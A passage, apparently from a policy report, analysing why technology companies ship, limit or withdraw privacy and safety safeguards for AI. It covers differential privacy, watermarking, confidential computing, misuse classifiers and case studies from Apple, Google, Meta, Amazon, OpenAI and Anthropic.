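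For *Are Data Experts Buying into Differentially Private Synthetic Data?*, Rosenblatt, Howe and Stoyanovich (2024) interviewed 17 data experts in the United States about artificial datasets generated with differential privacy. Most would use such data only as a last resort. One economist called adoption a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody will publish research based on this data until others do.

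Fourteen of the 17 participants were sceptical of existing methods, and 14 wanted to check results against the real data. Such checks limit the benefit, because somebody must keep the real data and run them. Participants feared false conclusions about minorities and unusual cases, which the added noise can distort. They also worried about staff time and money.

Only four of the 17 participants worked in industry, so this study is better evidence about how useful the protected data is than about how AI companies make decisions. But one of the four, a cryptographer at a large technology company, described a safeguard that customers would never see, which let the company's data scientists look at sensitive data only through a differentially private generator.

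### Five organisational explanations

The interviews offer some support for five explanations based on how companies and research groups are organised. In the table, a study is direct evidence if participants described the problem in their own work, and partial evidence if their answers only suggest it.

| Explanation | Direct evidence | Partial evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the problem | 2 studies: Lee and colleagues, Mink and colleagues | 1 study: Klymenko and colleagues |
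| Specialists are few | 1 study: Mink and colleagues | 3 studies: Klymenko and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, Rosenblatt and colleagues |
| Compliance sets the ceiling | 1 study: Lee and colleagues | 2 studies: Klymenko and colleagues, Mink and colleagues |
| Launch dates win | 2 studies: Lee and colleagues, Mink and colleagues | 1 study: Klymenko and colleagues |
| Research teams are rewarded for papers | None | 2 studies: Mink and colleagues, Rosenblatt and colleagues |

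People can also invent reasons afterwards. An answer deserves more trust if it embarrasses the speaker or if someone could check it.

**Some people who build AI products say safeguards aren't their job.** Some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed assigned the job to security programmers, web developers or the company's owner, while others said nobody was responsible. These answers are convenient for the people who gave them, and the study didn't test them by interviewing the security teams at the same companies. In the study by Lee and colleagues, five people said they ignored privacy because another team handled it. Others took privacy seriously because a separate team could reject their product. Assigning safeguards to a separate team may therefore work only if that team can block a launch.

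**There are few specialists.** This reason is the hardest of the five to dismiss as an excuse, because people rarely gain by admitting ignorance, and Mink and colleagues confirmed the gaps in knowledge with follow-up questions. Only one of their 21 participants had colleagues who specialised in the security of machine learning. That participant estimated that a company would need three or four such experts, costing millions of dollars a year. Small firms can't afford that, but large firms without these experts have probably chosen not to hire them.

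Six of the 35 participants interviewed by Lee and colleagues described compliance as a limit on how far their companies went to protect privacy. A lead designer said that when she argued for more privacy, her co-workers replied that the product already met the requirements. She was criticising her own workplace, so she had little reason to make this up. Her co-workers may have been making an excuse, since a company can do more than the legal minimum. *Between Promise and Practice* (2026), a review of 34 studies of how organisations see privacy technologies, found that regulation and reputation drive adoption. This supports the claim that rules get companies to act, but not that companies stop once they comply.

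Interviewees said that launch dates take priority over safeguards. This could easily be an excuse, because people often say "we had no time" when something else mattered more to them. None of the five studies tested whether teams with more time built more safeguards. The claim that careful engineers are promoted more slowly is more useful, because a company could check it against its own records.

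**Research teams are rewarded for papers.** None of the studies asked researchers how their employers reward them. Engineers complained that papers rarely explained how to use a method, but this may partly have been an excuse, since they had also missed available tools. Rosenblatt and colleagues, who are researchers themselves, partly agree with the engineers. They urge their field to stop relying on tidy public datasets and to test each method on at least one real problem with an outside partner.

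Organisational problems help explain a missing safeguard, beyond what cost explains, only if the safeguard would have benefited the company as a whole. None of these studies estimated whether the missing safeguards would have done so. The studies make it likely that the first four problems exist in some companies, but a company without any of them might have left out the same safeguards because of the expense.

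### The missing laboratories

Few if any participants in these studies can be identified as working at the laboratories that build the most capable models. Klymenko's participants worked for European companies, some in finance, telecoms and the car industry. Mink's participants built models for purposes such as forecasting sales and valuing property. Lee's participants may have included people from a leading laboratory, but the researchers had promised not to name any companies. Google partly funded Klymenko's study and employed three of its six authors, who took part as researchers rather than interviewees.

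A leading laboratory can train its own models with differential privacy, rent protected chips and pay for specialists, so a shortage of experts explains less of the problem there than at a small firm. Launch pressure may be at least as strong, since rivals release new models every few months. Interviews may never settle how much each factor matters, because employment agreements limit what people can say.

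## What customers say they want and what they do

Managers have to guess how customers will react to a safeguard. OpenAI ran two surveys to find out in April 2023, and the Wall Street Journal reported the results in August 2024. *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the main figures. People worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not.

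These answers conflict less than they appear to. The worldwide survey included people who might want to check someone else's writing, while the other covered people whose own text would carry the mark. The same person could also want a detector for other people's essays and still avoid a chatbot that marks their own.

### The condition about a rival

In the earlier example of two firms with similar chatbots, the 30% figure covers only the case where one firm marks its text and the other waits, so we can't tell from it what users would do if every chatbot marked its text. If most of them would then carry on as before, companies are stuck because nobody wants to go first, and a law binding them all would solve the problem. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) raised this possibility, asking whether the case was an especially intractable collective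 action problem. If the same users would cut back anyway, a law would only spread the loss across the industry. OpenAI could have distinguished these cases by asking half the users the same question without mentioning a rival, but the published figures include no such comparison.

Using ChatGPT less is also different from leaving. BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024) first reported that about a third of users would stop using the chatbot, then gave the correct figure further down. If 30% of users each cut their use by a fifth, total use would fall by 6%, and a subscriber who paid the same monthly fee for fewer messages would become more profitable. But a student who subscribed only to write essays might cancel. The survey is therefore compatible with almost any value of D, the profit lost when customers leave, from roughly zero to a serious loss.

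Stated intentions are weak evidence for other reasons too. People can threaten to leave without following through, and those who dislike a plan have a reason to exaggerate. Being asked also draws users' attention to something they might never have noticed, and to answer they have to imagine a rival that is just as good in every other way.

### The reaction to Claude's watermark

Customers got a chance to act in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text worldwide. This resembled the situation in OpenAI's survey because ChatGPT did not yet mark its text, although Google's Gemini did.

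Dozens of people wrote on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions because of the watermark, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). Business Insider spoke to four of them, and some supplied proof of cancellation. One of the four worked in public policy and had paid at least $100 a month. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), he worried that the mark would appear on original work that Claude had only translated or spell-checked, and said he was moving to Cursor and Grok.

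Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement. The company had an interest in saying so, but the cancellations announced in a few dozen posts would be too few to notice among its subscribers. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that people regularly claim on X to be cancelling AI subscriptions. Some users leaving in August also cited an unrelated newspaper article about the chief executive's wife.

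Most of these people were probably reacting to the announcement rather than to a change in Claude's writing. The Next Web (2026) reported that marking had begun on August 2, but Anthropic promised marking for models launched on or after that date and said older models would follow over the coming months. Anthropic hadn't released a detector, so customers couldn't check whether a given answer carried the mark.

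The technology writer John Gruber made the best-known complaint about quality in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. He argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a model should always choose the best word. In his view, a watermark that sometimes favours another word makes the text worse, even in a private chat that nobody will ever check.

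Gruber's description fits a green-list watermark, but Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which keeps the model's normal odds of choosing each word. Even without a watermark, Claude would not always choose the most likely next word.

Gruber's case against Google's thumbs-up data is stronger. A user who reads "mango and bananas" won't press thumbs-down just because "mango and pineapple" would have been slightly better. Google's side-by-side comparison avoids much of this problem because people saw both versions, though they may have read them less closely than a professional writer would. Part of Gruber's objection would apply even to a watermark with no effect on quality, because he considers it offensive for anything except his own needs to influence text he has asked for.

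Experts who replied to the critics mostly addressed quality. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor at the University of Sheffield, said that only very short texts lose quality and that this is why the European code of practice sets a threshold of 200 tokens (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa agreed. Both had co-chaired the drafting of the code, so they were defending their own work, but the published tests support them.

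Their replies do not help customers who fear what others will conclude from the mark. Anthropic says that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own words to detect, but that doesn't help people who have Claude translate their work. Many people might want such translations. CEPA, a policy institute, cites a British Council estimate that for every native speaker of English, about four others use it as an additional language. In *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, published in Monash Lens, a philosopher notes that a researcher who asks Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English gets the same mark as someone who asks it for a list of generic productivity tips. Researchers at CREATe, a copyright research centre, still think treating the two alike is reasonable at scale, given how the method works.

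According to Gizmodo, some users admitted that they didn't want clients or teachers who expected human work to find out they had used Claude. These customers object to the safeguard because it might work, so improving it would only give them more reason to leave.

### What people conclude from an AI label

Experiments suggest the honest users' worry is justified. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect.

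Participants reacted this way largely because they assumed that AI had written the whole piece without human supervision. Claude's customers fear that people will make the same assumption about work that Claude has only translated. A more specific label might prevent this, but the watermark can't provide the information such a label would need.

The experiment measured what people said they would share, which may differ from how they behave on a busy feed. According to Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge has pointed to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know media is AI-generated. Uuk's summary gives no figures. If Pasquarelli is right, a company that sells AI tools to marketers has a reason to avoid visible labels. An invisible watermark would reduce engagement only if someone ran a detector and displayed the result.

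### Spending after the announcement

No published data seem to compare Claude's consumer subscriptions before and after the announcement. *退訂潮？* ("A wave of cancellations?"), a 2026 Taiwanese report from 鉅亨網, cites tracking data that put recent revenue growth at Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at only 5.2%. Those data end on August 10, around the time of the announcement, so they can't show its effect.

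The best available data cover American businesses. Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, tracks which of its customers pay each AI vendor. The August figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and the October figures come from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

| Businesses paying the vendor | August 2026 | Change from July | October 2026 | Change from September |
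|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 43.8% | +0.34 points | 44.8% | +1.1 points |
| OpenAI | 39.8% | +0.09 points | 40.6% | No change |

If 30% of Anthropic's business customers had left, its share would have dropped to about 31%. Instead, it rose in the month of the backlash and was higher still by October. Anthropic's share does appear to have fallen by about 0.1 points in September while OpenAI's rose by 0.8, which could be a small, delayed effect of the backlash. New models, price cuts or revisions to the data could explain those changes just as well.

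A more serious limitation is that these numbers mostly describe customers with less reason to object to the watermark. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and code generally carries less of the watermark than prose does. Freelance writers and students, who have more reason to object, are largely missing. The numbers also leave out partial cancellations, because a firm that cancels half its subscriptions still counts as a customer.

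Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The watermark is unlikely to be the main cause. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest spenders in Ramp's data peaked in July, before the watermark announcement. Their spending per employee across all AI vendors fell 9.7% in August, which Ramp attributes to summer holidays, falling prices and a shift to cheaper models. Ramp also found little sign that businesses were moving to Chinese or open models, as some angry users had threatened to do.

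Customers sometimes act on a company's principles. Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* partly attributes this to Anthropic's refusal to support military uses. Fortune (2026) also describes widespread consumer support after that dispute. Super Bowl advertisements and new products arrived around the same time, so nobody knows how many people subscribed on principle. The dispute was also unusual because it was front-page news, and most safeguards get no publicity unless customers dislike them.

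### What people will pay for privacy

Privacy should be easier to sell than a watermark, because the customer gets the benefit. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein tested this by giving gift cards to 349 shoppers at a mall. One card was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases to the shopper's name.

Some shoppers received a $10 anonymous card and could swap it for a $12 card that wasn't anonymous. About 52% kept the anonymous card, giving up $2 for privacy. Others started with the $12 card and could swap it for the anonymous one, and only about 10% did. Both groups chose between the same two cards, but shoppers who started with the anonymous card were about five times as likely to choose it.

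A vendor that offered private processing as a paid extra might therefore conclude that hardly anyone wanted it, even though half its customers might refuse a discount for giving it up if it were standard. Low sales of an optional privacy feature are weak evidence that people don't value it. Results from a $2 difference on a gift card also may not apply to chatbot subscriptions, and comparable experiments in which people pay for a more private AI service are hard to find.

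People will sometimes pay extra for privacy when they can see how sellers differ. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), Tsai, Egelman and colleagues added simple privacy ratings to a shopping search engine. Participants paid about 60 cents more for items costing around $15 to buy from sites with better ratings.

A rating is much harder to produce for differential privacy. *"I Need a Better Description"* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) surveyed 2,424 people and found that they cared about the leaks differential privacy prevents and were more willing to share data when those leaks were less likely. But the descriptions companies used gave people haphazard and sometimes misleading expectations of what differential privacy would protect.

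In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested ways of explaining ε on 963 people. Explanations that gave the odds of a leak worked better than examples of the system's output or the usual descriptions, which leave ε out. People also became less willing to share their data as ε rose, so they can respond sensibly to a number that most companies never show them. But a clearer explanation doesn't solve the lemons problem, because customers still have to take the company's word for ε.

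### What businesses ask for

Large customers, unlike consumers, can negotiate. A hospital could require confidential computing (processing inside trusted execution environments) in its contract. Or it could settle for zero data retention, a promise that the vendor will not store prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer zero data retention to some business customers.

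The promise is cheaper than protected hardware and gives the hospital grounds to sue if the vendor breaks it. It also addresses the common worry that old prompts will pile up on someone else's servers until a hacker finds them. But it doesn't stop a dishonest employee or an intruder from reading a prompt while the model is processing it, and the hospital usually can't tell whether the vendor has deleted anything. The contract may still be good enough for many buyers, which would reduce G, the profit on extra sales that protected hardware could bring in.

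Evidence that businesses want more than a contractual promise comes mainly from people who sell technical safeguards. The research firm IDC surveyed more than 600 IT leaders in 2025 for the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. About 18% said their organisations already used confidential computing in production, and another 57% were testing it. These figures cover all computing, not just AI, and testing commits a company to very little. Neither the survey nor Ramp's payment records show how many buyers would have turned down a vendor that offered only a contract.

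Price clearly matters to customers. Ramp found that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, partly because some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff. If hardware protection reduced throughput by 17% and the vendor passed on the whole cost, the September price would rise to about $0.82, so customers could have had protected processing and still paid much less per token than in March. Perhaps few asked for it, or perhaps vendors never offered it.

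Businesses seem largely indifferent to text watermarks. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advised that Claude's watermark may not matter much to most companies, though the rules behind it could. The people who want text watermarks are mostly teachers, editors and readers, who don't choose the vendor.

Demand for confidential computing comes from paying customers, and remote attestation is supposed to let them verify what they have bought. But 84% of the IT leaders in IDC's survey named validating attestations as a challenge. A hospital that cannot validate them itself has to trust the vendor's account of its protected hardware, much as it would trust a promise to delete the data.

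## Company decisions to ship, limit or withdraw a safeguard

Apple, Google and Meta have all put hardware-protected AI in consumer products, although there is little evidence that consumers will pay extra for it. Each company wanted to offer AI features that needed a server, in a product whose users expected their data to stay private.

### Apple's private cloud

Apple has long told customers that their iPhones process personal data on the device where possible. The most capable AI models don't fit on a phone, so in 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, which runs larger models on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody except the user see the data, not even Apple's staff while a server is processing it. The servers must not keep the data afterwards, even for debugging. The protection is built into the service, so users don't have to turn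 it on.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. It had built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini, and according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, would run there on NVIDIA GPUs with Intel processors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. It did not disclose the cost, which it presumably recovers by selling phones.

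The new design accounts for weaknesses in the chips. For the components that could do the most damage if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's signing key should not be enough to forge the whole proof. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the service, which makes it harder to slip in a tampered one. Google Cloud says the two companies developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

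Apple uses homomorphic encryption too, but for much smaller jobs. Since 2024 its Photos app has used it to recognise landmarks. A small model on the phone picks out what may be a landmark and turns that part of the picture into a list of numbers. The phone encrypts the list, and Apple's server compares it with the lists for known landmarks without decrypting it. The server sends back scores that only the phone can decrypt. Each comparison multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results, so it avoids the long chains of multiplications that make encrypted language models slow.

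Apple turned this feature on by default. Encryption kept the photos secret, but the software developer Jeff Johnson objected that Apple had not asked users before their phones began sending out data derived from their photos.

Since 2016, Apple has used differential privacy to collect statistics, such as which emoji are popular, from people who agree to share analytics. Their devices add noise to the data before sending it. In 2025 Apple extended the method to requests for AI-generated emoji. The guarantee is weaker than people might expect from the name. Researchers who reverse-engineered Apple's Mac software in 2017 found that the total privacy loss (ε) could reach 16 a day, enough in principle to multiply an observer's odds of guessing correctly about a person's data by 8.9 million.

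### Google's keyboard and Pixel phones

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is a stronger example of differential privacy in a product. It suggests the next word using models that learn from what people type, but Google does not collect the typing for this. Each phone works out how its owner's text would change the model, limits the size of that change and sends only the change. Google's server combines the changes from thousands of phones and adds noise.

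In early 2024 Google reported that it had launched more than 30 of these models and that every neural network predicting the next word in Gboard now had a differential privacy guarantee. The values of ε ranged from about 1 to 13.7. At 13.7, an observer's odds could still rise by a factor of about 880,000, but the guarantee covers everything a phone contributes, whereas VaultGemma's covers only a single sequence of text.

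Keyboard models suit the technique unusually well because they have only a few million parameters, they need to learn common phrases rather than rare facts, and the noise can hide each person among millions of others. The technique took engineering work and reduced accuracy somewhat, but it let Google learn from text that the company would have found hard to justify collecting.

Google turned to protected hardware for larger models. Google's *Private AI Compute* lists two Pixel features that use the system: Magic Cue, which offers suggestions based on what the user is doing, and the Recorder app, which summarises transcripts in more languages than before. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the servers combine Google's own AI chips with a trusted execution environment from AMD. Google gave a reason similar to Apple's, saying it wanted cloud models to offer the privacy that people expect from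 processing on the phone.

### Meta and the encryption promise in WhatsApp

Meta has no comparable reputation for privacy, but its messaging service WhatsApp encrypts messages and promises that only the people in a conversation can read them. An ordinary AI service on Meta's computers therefore can't summarise them. In April 2025, Meta announced a system called Private Processing to get around this (Meta, 2025). Its use is optional, and people can stop others from using AI features on messages in their most sensitive chats.

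Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how a phone sends a request. The phone first obtains an anonymous credential showing that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp. It connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta. It then checks the server's attestation against a public log at Cloudflare, a separate company, and sends the messages only if the server is running software listed there.

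The relay guards against an attack that attestation alone would not catch. If Meta knew whose request was arriving, it could send one person's messages to a machine with a hidden flaw while handling everyone else's properly. With the relay, an attacker who wanted one user's messages would have to compromise the whole system.

Outside auditors found problems before the launch. Meta hired the security firm NCC Group in January 2025 to examine the message summaries, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by a second firm, Trail of Bits, describes several flaws that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, all of which Meta has since fixed. Trail of Bits warns that any input the attestation fails to measure can become a vulnerability. The safeguard therefore costs more than the hardware, because a smaller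 company that rents the same chips and skips the audits could easily ship such flaws.

According to the white paper, NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, and data passes unencrypted between H100s working together. To protect that data, Meta relies partly on the difficulty of tapping such fast connections.

In May 2026 Meta extended the system from message features to a chatbot. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, which would roll out over the following months. Meta does not save these conversations, and the messages disappear by default.

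Meta made a different choice for Muse, the personal agent it launched in September 2026. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Muse gives each user a separate virtual machine and sends limited data out of it to run the model and monitor the service. This separates users from one another but doesn't by itself prevent Meta from accessing their data. Later that month, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta's new motto* that a mode Meta couldn't access was still to come, and that Meta trained its models on conversations with Muse unless users opted out.

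According to Fried, Meta has taken a new interest in privacy because an agent is of little use unless people trust it with their email, finances and health records. Meta also hopes to earn a small fee on purchases made through Muse, so losing advertising data matters less. It is hard to tell whether customers would have demanded the protection, because Meta decided it needed their trust before it had much chance to find out.

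These cases have an unusually large G in the adoption inequality. For Private Processing, G is the value of WhatsApp's AI features to Meta, because without this safeguard Meta would have had to drop those features or break its encryption promise.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't seem to have had an equivalent in early December 2026. OpenAI is the closest to offering one. On November 25 it began testing a service called Private Inference, but only with a small group of business customers, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). TMTPost's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* describes the service as an alpha version with no published price.

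Anthropic published research on hardware-protected inference in 2025 but doesn't appear to offer it in the Claude app. Google protects some features on Pixel phones this way, but apparently not ordinary conversations in the Gemini app. An iPhone user may therefore get hardware protection for a request to a model built with Gemini technology, but not for a conversation with Google's own chatbot. The chips can evidently handle such models, so something about the products must explain why the protection is missing.

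One obstacle to encrypting chatbot conversations is that the company is a party to them. According to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025), encrypting a message on its way to OpenAI doesn't stop OpenAI from reading it, and features such as long-term memory need continued access to users' data. A summary of unread messages can be deleted once the user has read it, but a chatbot that remembers last month's conversation has to store information from it. Engineers could encrypt that memory with a key held on the user's phone, but they would then have to redesign the features that rely on it.

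Lawsuits have given OpenAI a reason to try encrypting chats so that it cannot read them. In 2025 a court ordered it to keep even temporary and deleted chats, and the New York Times demanded users' conversations as evidence in a copyright case. In response, OpenAI added on-device encryption of chats to its "long-term roadmap". A company cannot hand over conversations it cannot read, so legal demands encourage encryption much as liability for leaks does, even without a breach.

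Zero data retention can make misuse harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but its existing checks for zero-retention customers examined each interaction separately. OpenAI therefore previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. The system would send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

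Anthropic had responded to the same problem by requiring business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models, to let it keep their data for 30 days. It soon relaxed the rule. Under its new plan, customers with zero-retention agreements would store the data themselves or with certain cloud companies. Until that was ready, eligible businesses could use Fable 5 without Anthropic keeping any of their data. The two companies had at first made opposite choices between privacy and monitoring. Competition for business customers may have pushed Anthropic towards OpenAI's position, though the timing alone can't prove it.

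Meta went further than either in WhatsApp. Its white paper says that some models inside Private Processing may classify what users send, but that Meta designed the system so that the company can't infer the result, even from the amount of data passing between machines. A classifier could therefore block an answer without Meta learning that someone had asked a dangerous question. This lack of visibility is easier to accept for message summaries than for a model that can find security flaws in software.

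### Amazon's proofs

Amazon has used formal verification mostly to protect its own cloud business. Customers write rules about who may open their files, and a small mistake can expose a whole database. Amazon's software translates a rule into logic and uses an automated solver to check whether any possible request from a stranger would get through. If a rule admits any request that comes from the office network or carries a certain label, the solver can produce a request from outside the office that gets through because it has the label.

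Amazon later spent four years rebuilding the engine that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud, and proving that the new version behaves as specified. It deployed the new engine in 2024 and reported that it ran three times as fast as the old one, because the proofs let engineers rewrite slow code without fear of changing the engine's decisions. Verification usually raises a developer's costs, but here it also saved money, and a faster engine is worth a lot at Amazon's scale.

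In August 2025 Amazon began selling a related safeguard for AI answers, Automated Reasoning checks, as an option for businesses building on its Bedrock service. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and a language model turns it into logical rules for the company to review. For example, one rule might grant parental leave after 12 months of service. If a chatbot tells someone who joined eight months ago that they qualify, the software translates the answer into logic and the solver finds that it contradicts the rule.

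Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99% for its safeguard, which translates ordinary language into logic and checks it with a solver. The solver's reasoning is exact, so the remaining errors come mainly from the translation. The product works because a handbook already supplies most of the specification, whereas a general chatbot has no such specification. The company that pays for each check also benefits from it by avoiding the embarrassment of a wrong answer.

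### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers mainly protect people who are not customers. These models screen users' requests and Claude's answers, and block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Hardly any customer would pay extra for them, and a few researchers with legitimate biology questions would rather do without them.

In early 2025, Anthropic published measurements of prototype classifiers for Claude. The classifiers reduced the success rate of a set of attempts to get round Claude's training from 86% to 4.4%. They also needed 23.7% more computing and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. A company that spends €5 million a year on GPUs would need about €1.2 million of extra capacity a year, slightly more than the highest estimate for hardware protection of patient notes. If it received 10 million ordinary requests a day, it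 would also refuse 38,000 more of them.

Anthropic nevertheless released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind in May 2025. Its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protection for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the protection as a precaution.

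The policy seems to have led Anthropic to deploy the classifiers when demand had not. It made them a condition of releasing Opus 4, so Anthropic had to weigh their cost against all of the model's revenue. WhatsApp's encryption promise had a similar effect on Meta's AI features. However, a company can change its own policy more easily than it can change a law, and Anthropic may also have feared damage to its reputation if Claude helped with an attack. Outsiders cannot tell how much the written policy added to that motive.

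Once the classifiers were in use, Anthropic had a strong reason to make them cheaper. A version it described in January 2026 first runs a light check on every conversation, partly by reading signals the model already produces, and sends only suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more computing. The company put the extra computing at about 1% and refusals at 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At 1%, the €1.2 million cost would fall to about €50,000. Waiting until a safeguard is cheap can therefore be a mistake, because engineers may not work on reducing its cost until a product depends on it.

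### Apple's image matching

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos being uploaded to iCloud. Like the classifiers, it would mainly have protected people other than the user. The iPhone would compute a short code for each photo, compare it with codes for known abuse images without revealing the result on the device, and attach an encrypted voucher to the upload. Apple could open the vouchers only after an account had about 30 matches.

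The threshold relied on splitting a key into pieces. In a version that needs two pieces, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is a point on the line. Someone with only the point (1, 7) learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. With a second point, (2, 9), the line must rise by 2 at each step, so it crosses the axis at 5, which is the key. Apple's scheme used a curve that takes 30 points to determine, and each matching photo supplied one.

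Apple had asked academic cryptographers to review the protocol, and they supported its privacy claims. The image codes were less robust, since other researchers soon created harmless pictures that had the same code as an unrelated picture. Apple replied that it had planned for this with the threshold, a second check on its servers and human review. It estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

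Most critics objected to the system's purpose. More than 90 civil society groups warned that a government could order Apple to add political or religious images to the list, and the cryptography that hid the list from users would also make such a change hard to notice. Apple said it would refuse such orders, but it postponed the system within a month and dropped it in December 2022, the same day it announced stronger encryption for iCloud. In 2023 an Apple executive explained the decision by warning of a slippery slope towards wider surveillance, an argument the company had rejected two years earlier.

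Withdrawing a safeguard also carried legal risk. In December 2024 a woman sued Apple for abandoning a safeguard it had designed, after images of her abuse had circulated for years. A cautious lawyer could cite the case as a reason never to announce a safeguard.

### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google withdrew the Privacy Sandbox, a programme it launched in 2019 to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from one website to another. One part of the programme was meant to tell advertisers how many sales an advertisement had produced, using trusted execution environments to combine the data and differential privacy to hide individuals. The Privacy Sandbox was not an AI product, but few other commercial projects have tried to use both techniques on such a scale.

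Google's plan to remove cookies from its Chrome browser was meant to benefit ordinary users, but advertising companies had to rebuild their software and would get noisier data. Criteo, one of these companies, reported in 2024 that websites would lose an average of 60% of their advertising revenue from Chrome if Google removed cookies then. Criteo depended on cookies, so it had reason to emphasise the losses. Britain's competition regulator was also supervising the plan because it feared that Google would gain an advantage over rivals with less data of their own.

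In 2024 Google abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, which left advertisers little reason to use Privacy Sandbox, its more private replacement. In October 2025 the company retired most of the programme, citing low adoption and doubts about its value. The techniques worked well enough to run, but cookies were already in place and gave advertisers better data.

### Comparing the decisions

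| Case | Who pays | Who benefits | Size of model | Existing promise to users | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Its customers | Large | Process data on the device where possible | Little visible |
| Apple's encrypted photo search | Apple | Its customers | Small | Same | Little visible |
| Google's keyboard models | Google | Keyboard users | A few million parameters | Typing stays on the phone | Little visible |
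| Google's Private AI Compute | Google | Pixel owners | Large | Some features keep data on the phone | Apple had gone first |
| Meta's Private Processing | Meta | WhatsApp users | Large | Nobody else can read messages | Distrust of Meta |
| OpenAI's Private Inference (pilot) | Not yet known | Business customers | Large | Zero data retention for some | Lawsuits, rival offers |
| Amazon's proofs for its cloud | Amazon | Amazon and its customers | None needed | Customers control access | Publicised data leaks |
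| Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic | Mostly outsiders | Large | Its own risk policy | Little legal pressure |
| Apple's image matching (dropped) | Apple | Abused children | Small | Privacy on the device | Strong, on both sides |
| Google's Privacy Sandbox (mostly retired) | Google and advertisers | Chrome users | No large model | End of tracking cookies | Regulator, advertisers |

Model size explains only some of these decisions. Homomorphic encryption and differentially private training first reached products that used tiny models, as expected from their measured performance penalties. But Apple extended hardware protection to its most demanding tasks, and OpenAI is testing it with its most powerful models.

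A company's specific promises to users predict these decisions better than its reputation for privacy does. Meta shipped hardware protection to ordinary chatbot users before OpenAI did, despite its weaker reputation for privacy. Apple, Google and Meta each had a product in which sending readable data to a server would have contradicted what they had told users. ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's own computers from the start, so adding features to it broke no such promise. A promise could also count against a safeguard, as when Apple's critics used the company's statements about privacy to attack its image matching.

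Amazon used proofs and Google put a safeguard in its keyboard because each solved a problem the company already had. Google no longer had such a need for the Privacy Sandbox once it decided to keep cookies.

The table also fits the prediction about externalities. Nearly every safeguard that lasted protected the company itself or its own customers. Of the two that mainly served outsiders, Apple dropped one, and Anthropic shipped the other under a self-imposed rule. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, particularly since Apple's critics had serious objections unrelated to who paid for the safeguard.

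### Decisions that companies don't announce

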